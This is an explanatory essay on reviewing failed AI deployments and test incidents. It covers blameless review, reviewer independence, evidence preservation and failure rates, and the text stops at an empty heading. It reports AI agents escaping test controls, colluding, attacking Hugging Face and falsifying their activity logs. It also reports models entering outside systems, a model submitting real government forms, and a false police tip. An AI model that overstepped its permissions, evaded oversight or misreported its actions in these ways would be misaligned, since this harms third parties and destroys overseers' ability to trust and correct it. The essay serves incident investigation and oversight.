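# Reviewing failed AI deployments: post-incident methods and hindsight bias

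## What a post-incident review of an AI deployment is for

A post-incident review is a structured inquiry, after a failure, into what happened, why it happened and what should change. Aviation authorities, hospitals and software companies have long conducted such reviews. When an AI system fails, reviewers also have to judge whether it was reasonable to use the system at all, given what the people responsible knew at the time.

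Each of these questions needs its own evidence, so a review can't answer them all just by taking one investigation deeper. In an invented example, a shop that sells gas heaters puts a support chatbot on its website. The shop licensed the language model from a developer and wrote the chatbot's instructions itself. One evening in January, a customer asks whether she can bring her patio heater into the living room. The chatbot replies that she can if she opens a window. That night she is taken to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

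Reviewers can establish what happened from the transcript, the version of the model that was live that evening, and the pages of the product manual that the software fetched before the chatbot replied. With those records, they could finish in an afternoon.

None of this explains why the chatbot gave that reply. The manual may have lost its warning page when someone converted it to text, the shop may have instructed the chatbot never to leave a customer without a solution, or the model may have picked up the line about the window from training data about some other appliance. To test these explanations, the reviewers have to put the page back or take the instruction out, then ask the question again many times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers might cover AI systems, warns against stopping at "the chatbot hallucinated", because poisoned training data, a hostile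 prompt and a badly written system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) call for different preventive measures.

Whether the shop should have launched is a separate question, and reviewers need documents from before the launch to answer it. Suppose the shop had tested the chatbot on 200 questions, all about deliveries and refunds, and an employee had asked in writing how it would handle safety questions but got no reply. Then the decision to launch was poor, and would have been even if nobody had ever asked about a patio heater. Suppose instead that the shop had tested 2,000 safety questions without getting one dangerous answer, and had added a rule that passed gas questions to a person, but the rule failed that evening for some obscure reason. Then the decision looks defensible, even though the customer still ended up in hospital. The reviewers might reach either verdict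 without finding out why the model gave the answer it did.

### Terms

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to use, whether by public release, inside a customer's organisation, or inside the developer's own company. It includes evaluation runs in which the system has real access, for instance to the open internet. This definition is wider than "product release", which would exclude several of the cases from 2026.

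Authorities disagree about whether an AI incident must involve actual harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment) and calls a potential harm an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, mostly does too. Its one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" generally.

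A broad definition of "incident" is more useful for review than a narrow one. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. This includes *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. They argue for counting near misses largely because they are so common. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI failures follow similar proportions, an investigator who waits for an injury will miss most of the evidence. Wei and Heim make their argument conditional on that similarity, which nobody has shown.

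*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case whose classification depends on the definition used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form there. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. Under the OECD's definition this is probably a hazard. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary guidance with a category that seems to fit better. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise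 its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies therefore define a near miss in relation to loss of control, while Wei and Heim define it in relation to harm, so the visa applications can be a full incident under the agencies' definition and a near miss under Wei and Heim's.

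A *blameless review* looks for causes in the system and promises not to punish people for what they disclose. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's engineers handle outages, says the writer of a review should assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". But O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements*, from a guide to post-incident reviews, adds that a company must not ignore or tolerate gross negligence or harmful acts.

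The *launch file* is the set of documents that existed when the decision to deploy was made: test results, recorded concerns, and approvals. Sidhu and colleagues name some of the records that belong in it, including registers of assumed risks and the pathways for approval and escalation. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) urged developers to record their assumptions and trade-offs in standard templates, mainly to help later users. The file is valuable to a reviewer because it predates the accident. Someone who writes a memo afterward may be honest, but they are recalling events when they already know the outcome.

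### Learning and accountability

Post-incident review comes from fields where mistakes can kill people. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) governing text, *Annex 13* (2024), makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation, not assigning blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) therefore requires any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame to be separate from the safety investigation. Hospitals also review individual cases. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that both fields use detailed reports to review single events and to look for patterns across many. Software engineers adopted the practice later. Google traces its blameless culture to healthcare and avionics. Its "postmortem" is a written record of an incident,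 its impact, what people did to contain it, its root causes and the follow-up.

Learning is best kept apart from blame because people who expect to be fined stop volunteering information. Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems with both goals are rare, because the two goals require conflicting designs. The best-known system that separates them is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has NASA run the system because NASA is not a regulator. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

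That record is impressive, but it doesn't establish that protection from punishment is enough. The American railways have a copy of the scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Evidence from computing is weaker still. IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better* reports a survey of 200 security and IT professionals, which estimated that 47% of incidents went unreported for fear of professional repercussions. VikingCloud, which ran the survey, is a cybersecurity company, so the figure warrants caution, though it is consistent with the aviation experience.

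Accountability also has its own benefits. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumers' identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% once companies had to report data breaches to their state's attorney general, and deterrence may explain the drop. A fully blameless regime would lose this benefit.

For AI deployments, the conflict between learning from an incident and judging the decisions behind it is sharpest over the decision to launch. A blameless review is well suited to establishing what happened and why, but poorly suited to judging whether the launch was reasonable, because Google's form of it starts from the assumption that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is a sensible way to get engineers to talk, but it isn't evidence that the decision was reasonable, because nobody has tested it. An organisation that wants both to learn and to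 judge the decision needs a review for learning and a separate examination of the decision against a stated standard.

Even then, the two exercises draw on the same facts. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repetition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, proposes pilot schemes to give legal safe harbour to developers who report early and candidly, but such protection has not yet been adopted for AI.

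### What makes AI failures harder to review

An engineer investigating an ordinary software fault can usually hope to find the faulty line, because a person wrote it. A language model's behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data, and the people who trained it may be unable to trace that behaviour back to its cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter its users. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that changes that had each looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI had the best access to the evidence, and its explanation was still a hypothesis. Some failures are easier to trace. When the Grok chatbot began to bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations the following month, its developer, xAI, could point to a change somebody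 had made to the text of the system prompt.

Chance also makes incidents hard to review, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, lists this among the obstacles to forensic work because investigators struggle to reproduce incidents. If the chatbot in the heater case gives the dangerous answer once in 500 tries, a reviewer who repeats the question 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer (0.998 to the power of 100). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer needs about 1,500 repetitions.

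All of that assumes that reviewers can still query the same model. Developers update models, change the software around them and withdraw old versions, sometimes before anyone knows there is something to review. Hoefer describes another episode that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September. Investigators can still examine aircraft wreckage after two months, but a hosted model may have been replaced by then unless somebody deliberately kept the old one, along with its prompts and logs.

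Responsibility for an AI product is also split among several parties, and so is the evidence. The heater shop is the deployer, the company that offered the model to customers, and it has the transcript and the instructions. The developer knows how it trained the model and whether it changed anything that week. A contractor may have built the part that fetches manual pages. Participants at the NIST workshop observed that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control records that an investigator needs, and they wanted contracts to settle audit rights and the supply of evidence in advance. Sidhu and colleagues add that no single party can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

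### Failures that began in testing

Several of the best-documented cases of 2026 did not involve a released product. The visa applications came out of testing, as did the largest case of the year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August, the same day that outside researchers published theirs. Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research.

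These tests can be reviewed as deployments because the systems reached real servers and real government forms, and outsiders had to deal with the results. Somebody decided to run a particular model, with particular permissions, behind particular barriers, and had some grounds for thinking the barriers adequate. Reviewers can ask the same questions about that decision as they would about a launch. A sealed test is different, because things are supposed to go wrong there and reviewing it like a failed product would miss the point of testing. The records may well be thinner than for a public release, since companies have less reason to document a test run. But the developer holds the model, the logs and the test environment itself, with no deployer in between. It still won't have all the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports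 that, in the July case, Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

The same article summarises what METR thinks a full investigation should find out: which models acted, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this work to take weeks or months. The list covers what happened, why, and what should change, but not whether it had been reasonable to run the evaluation in that form.

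Lawmakers have been slow to make such events subject to review. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

Readers have two reasons to distrust even a review completed by competent people. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Exhaustion bias, which is not an established term, is the distortion that results when reviewers stop because they have run out of people, time or ideas, and readers then assume the list of errors is complete.

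## Choosing the reviewer and securing access

A developer can investigate its own failed deployment, pay a firm to do it, or invite outsiders who take no fee. In a few industries, a government investigator will examine the failure whether or not the company agrees.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Everything it has kept | Days | Over its own staff |
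| A firm it hires | The client pays and usually sets the questions | Wide, by contract | Months | None of its own |
| Outsiders it invites | No fee, but they need to be invited again | Whatever the developer agrees to | Weeks | None |
| A statutory investigator | High | Wide, by law | A year or more | Subpoenas |

### How the choice affects the findings

No outside reviewer can start faster than the developer. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reading transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests the same day because Claude models appeared to have reached the open internet. By the next day, its staff had identified three incidents in which models had entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

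Working that quickly made the first review less thorough. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to search them, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

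Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept reasoning that the internet they were using was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had leaned towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. Both mistakes made the company look better than it should have. Its stake in the answer could explain them, but haste explains them just as well.

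A hired firm is more independent, but it still works for a client. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, another car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. When California's regulators accused Cruise of not telling them about the dragging, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents, far more than an uninvited outsider could have obtained.

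Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, harshly criticized the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The lawyers and the prosecutors applied different tests, and companies settle for many reasons. Still, on the issue that put Cruise in the most legal danger, the hired firm's finding was milder than the company's later admission.

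The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, does not need a company's consent to investigate. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published preliminary facts after about two months and reached its conclusions after 20 months. It found that the immediate cause was that the car's safety operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. A firm working for Uber would have had less freedom to investigate so broadly.

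The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It still depends on companies for technical knowledge and lets them take part in investigations as "parties", but it sets the conditions. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation because Tesla had published information about the crash without the agency's approval.

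The NTSB could investigate Uber because a car was involved. No American agency has a similar role for AI in general. In an article about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct (summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*).

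### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to work out what agents it was testing had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company on this. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they communicated, hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some falsified parts of their own activity records.

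On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The reviewers would ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design had contributed. OpenAI added the last question, which was a fair one. METR found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were accidentally impossible.

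The review's scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore explain much of what happened and some of why, but could say almost nothing about what should change or whether OpenAI had acted reasonably in running the test.

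OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Both reasons are understandable, but according to OpenAI's own public account, related behaviour had begun in May and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.

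OpenAI had planned for two days of work on its premises. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and to allow more experiments. It did so again on 15 and 16 August because the team had pointed out in its second draft that the data were incomplete. During the first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. That brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

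The reviewers then tested whether this was enough by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They estimated that the agents in their sample had produced well over 95% of the messages in the main channel, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This check is more useful than the size of the sample, because without it readers can't tell whether a developer has handed over a representative selection.

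METR's team talked with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it directly. It also had no access to the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

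Most of those credits went toward reading the transcripts. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings.

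METR lists three concerns about relying on AI analysts. The analysts made errors that the team took some time to notice, so they probably made others that it never noticed. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. The analysts might also have misled the reviewers on purpose; the team saw no instance of this but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Wijk said in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, that the main problem was that the AI was "very credulous". METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

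The shortage of time also affected the substance of the review. Cotra told the New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood some of the main facts about how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Until the third visit, the reviewers thought one important agent's name referred to a project phase. If OpenAI had kept to its original two days, METR would have had to publish its early account of the incident, which it later revised substantially.

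Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

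### Was it independent?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, is one of the investigation's sharpest critics, although Redwood took part in it. He told the New York Times, in the article The Indian Express republished, that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI's report covers the full two months, but in less depth. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims, so for most of the period the public has only OpenAI's account.

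Other critics object to the arrangement as a whole. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the argument that trade secrets make deeper access impossible. She says outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) contains similar complaints about four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November, in which the company can choose some of the staff assessors may interview.

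METR had answered part of this criticism in its report. OpenAI paid it nothing, answered its questions and gave it broader data when it asked. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and considers it very valuable that a company brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still running. In a footnote, METR admits that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

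The footnote makes METR more credible, but it also confirms the critics' main point. The pressure came from METR's need for access to OpenAI's transcripts, which donors can't provide. It did not come from money, since METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The NTSB's investigators had no such worry when they wrote about Uber, because Uber could not stop them from investigating its next crash. I would not infer from this that METR's facts are wrong, because it tested its data and reported its own failures in detail. The harm is more likely to be in what METR emphasized and in the topics that the agreement excluded from the start.

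### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of how incidents should be investigated. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log misbehaviour by their agents routinely and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers.

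Beyond the basic facts of the behaviour, it proposes that investigators establish how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Its other questions concern the developer's remedy and the cause in training, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly.

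The access METR asks for follows from these questions. Investigators have to run the model in similar situations to find out whether an agent would have gone further. To find out where the behaviour came from, they need to search the training data for earlier instances, and ideally remove parts of the data and see what changes. They also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and interviews with staff. At OpenAI, the team had nearly complete transcripts and some interviews, but could not run the main model and had no mandate to look into training. Developers can choose to grant more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

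METR accepts a trade-off between speed and depth when sharing findings. Because a full investigation would be slow, a narrower one could first give the public and other affected parties the basic facts. Its later work for Anthropic adds a rule that the developer may redact confidential material, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether any findings depend on it.

Two assessments from the autumn of 2026, neither an incident review, show how much the effect of such terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its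 main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence is missing, but can't check the conclusions against it.

METR is also investigating the four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems, and it has better terms than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

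METR does not appear to have published the results by early November 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the work as under way in October, and METR's list of updates, whose latest entry is dated 5 November, contains no such report. The list is weak evidence, because it also omits the August investigation of OpenAI. METR did publish a report on Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the two projects are separate.

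### Keeping the evidence

Access is of little use to a reviewer if the evidence is gone. American aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. The equivalent evidence for an AI system is the exact version of the model, its instructions, the software and tools around it, the test environment, the logs and the launch file.

The OpenAI case shows how easily some of this evidence can be lost even when a company cooperates. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a week after the period under review had ended. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages by then, but could not rule it out. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the reviewers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

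OpenAI sensibly contained the main model by locking it away, but this also meant that nobody could repeat what the model had done. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and varied the evidence they saw, which helped to overturn its first explanation. A developer could contain a model and still allow this kind of testing by sealing it and letting named reviewers run it in an isolated environment.

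The EU AI Act restricts changes to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, after a serious incident. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. In the United States, courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. That protects the other side in the lawsuit, but it doesn't oblige a developer to keep an old model in working order for safety investigators.

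### Who must report, and who may investigate

Reporting duties have spread faster than powers to investigate. Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice have two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the main high-risk rules do not apply yet.

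The Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts, require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and fine providers. But these powers are for checking compliance and assessing systemic risks, and the Act does not set up a body like the NTSB to investigate accidents. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Since most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model, a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the Act did not apply to much of what happened.

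California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not create a team of technical investigators, and state officials say it did not even require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

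Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained to the New York Times that he could not know whether the OpenAI incident was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. He backs the FRONTIER Act and wants to add his name to the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the article, as republished by The Indian Express, these bipartisan bills would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither is law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies and can compel them to hand over documents, but its job is to find violations of the law, not to explain why a model behaved as it did.

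Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modeled on the NTSB. Common Dreams reports that it would have its own technical staff and the power to compel documents and testimony, and could work with groups such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only after clear triggers and stay confined to the incident, and the law would shield certain confidential information. The power to compel evidence would remove the need for an invitation, but it would not by itself solve the problem of speed. The Uber investigation took 20 months, and developers replace models much faster than that. The new agency would therefore need a rule requiring evidence to be preserved from the first day, before its investigators decided whether to take the case.

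### Terms to settle before a review starts

If no law sets the terms of a review, reviewers have to negotiate them, and they have the most leverage before they agree to put their names on the review.

1. Scope: write down the questions and, next to them, everything the review will leave out. Record who added or removed each item. If the heater shop from the earlier example offers its chatbot's transcripts but not its launch file, the reviewers can explain the dangerous answer but can't judge the decision to launch.
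2. Dates: start at the first known warning sign and end when the effects stopped. Let the reviewers extend the period if the evidence leads outside it, and tie the length of the work to the amount of material.
3. Evidence preservation: before anyone repairs the system, copy the model, instructions, tools, environment and logs, with a time for each action. Ask suppliers and victims to keep their records too. Agree on how the reviewers will test whether the data are complete.
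4. Model access: say which models the reviewers may run, with which safeguards switched off, and in what secure setting. If the developer has withdrawn a model, settle who can reactivate it. If AI systems will do much of the reading, allow time for people to check their work, and preferably use a model that played no part in the incident.
5. Interviews: let the reviewers choose whom to talk to, and release staff from confidentiality for that purpose, as Anthropic has done for METR. Mother Jones reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, accepted terms under which OpenAI selects the staff.
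6. Publication: give the reviewers the final say over their conclusions. Limit redactions to defined categories and set a deadline for them. The reviewers should be free to disclose that redactions took place and whether any conclusion depends on the missing material.

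## Reconstructing what happened and why

Once reviewers have access, they should gather the records, put them in chronological order and find out how far the failure reached before they look for causes. A team that starts with causes can end up collecting only the evidence that bears on its first guess.

### Collecting the records

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into three groups. The first is activity logs, which record, with times, everything that went into and came out of the system: the system prompt, the user's messages, any text the software fetched, the model's written reasoning, and its answers and actions. They want logs for each component because the fault may lie in the model or in the ordinary software that usually surrounds it (the "scaffolding"), which assembles prompts, operates tools and filters answers.

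The second group is system documentation. It covers how the developer trained the model, what changed in each version, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The third group covers the tools the system used, including their versions, what the system could do with them, the errors they returned, and their state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

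Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, including design changes after launch. In the earlier heater shop example, the reviewers would need the transcript, the saved versions of the chatbot's instructions, the converted manual, the developer's release notes, the test results and the launch approval.

Companies often delete some of this before anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when an investigation looks likely, and setting a longer one from the start for riskier work, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Insurers could also give companies a reason to keep logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage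 or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that report would be hard to produce without logs.

### A timeline that runs forward

The timeline should start before the launch and run forward. A reviewer who works backward from the injury will pick out the events that led to it and pass over whatever else people were dealing with that week. Each entry needs a note of who knew about the event at the time, and of the record that supports this. For the heater shop, it might look like this:

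| Date | Event | Who knew at the time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A contractor converts the manuals to text. The warning page is a scanned image and comes out blank. | Nobody, though the software logged an error | Conversion log |
| 24 September | The shop instructs the chatbot never to leave a customer without a solution. | The product manager and marketing | Saved instructions |
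| 10 October | An employee asks by email how the chatbot will handle safety questions. | The employee; the manager may not have opened the email | Mail server |
| 20 October | The chatbot passes 200 test questions about deliveries and refunds. | The product manager | Test results |
| 1 November | The manager approves the launch. | The manager and the director | Approval form |
| 12 December | The developer updates the model. | The developer; the shop received a notice | Release notes |
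| 9 January | The chatbot tells a customer she can use a patio heater indoors if she opens a window. | The customer | Transcript |
| 12 January | The customer's husband phones the shop. | Customer service | Call record |

The third column is the hardest to fill in. An unopened email proves that the manager could have known about the concern, but not that he did. The table also shows that the developer changed the model between the test and the accident, so the shop never tested the version that gave the dangerous answer. No single document would have revealed this.

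Public statements can help a reviewer work out when a company learned of a problem. *Anthropic status* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a notice from 9 September 2025 about faults that had made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The notice described two bugs, one of them affecting "a small percentage" of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. On 17 September it published a full account of three bugs, one of which had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Someone who read only the final account might assume that Anthropic had known all this on 9 September. However, the notices record only what the company was willing to announce, and a reviewer would need its internal messages to learn what its engineers knew.

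### How far the failure reached

One transcript shows that a failure happened but not how often. Reviewers should search for other cases before settling on a cause, because the pattern may point to it. If every dangerous answer from the heater chatbot came after 12 December, the model update is a possible cause. If the answers all concern products whose warnings were scanned images, the contractor's conversion is a more likely cause.

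Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of this kind. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest dated from April, and the search began on 23 July. If Anthropic had applied the 30-day limit to its test transcripts, it would have found nothing from April.

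Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, whereas six in 100 would have suggested that Claude did this routinely. A reviewer can use the rate to compare two models or test environments that had different amounts of use, and to estimate how many cases to expect if nothing changes.

But the rate depends on which runs are counted. All the incidents happened in environments built by one outside company, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The July post doesn't say how many runs had this access. If 1,000 did, Claude broke into real systems in 0.6% of the runs where it had the chance, which is far more worrying than one in 23,500.

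Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts. With the fourth incident, the total came to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The failure now looks almost 3,000 times rarer than in July, even though Anthropic had found more of it, because the wider search included many transcripts from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A useful denominator includes only the runs in which the failure could have happened.

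A denominator can't correct for cases the search missed either. Reviewers can estimate how many there were by reading a random sample of the runs the search didn't flag. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but its designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

### Five whys, fault trees and CAST

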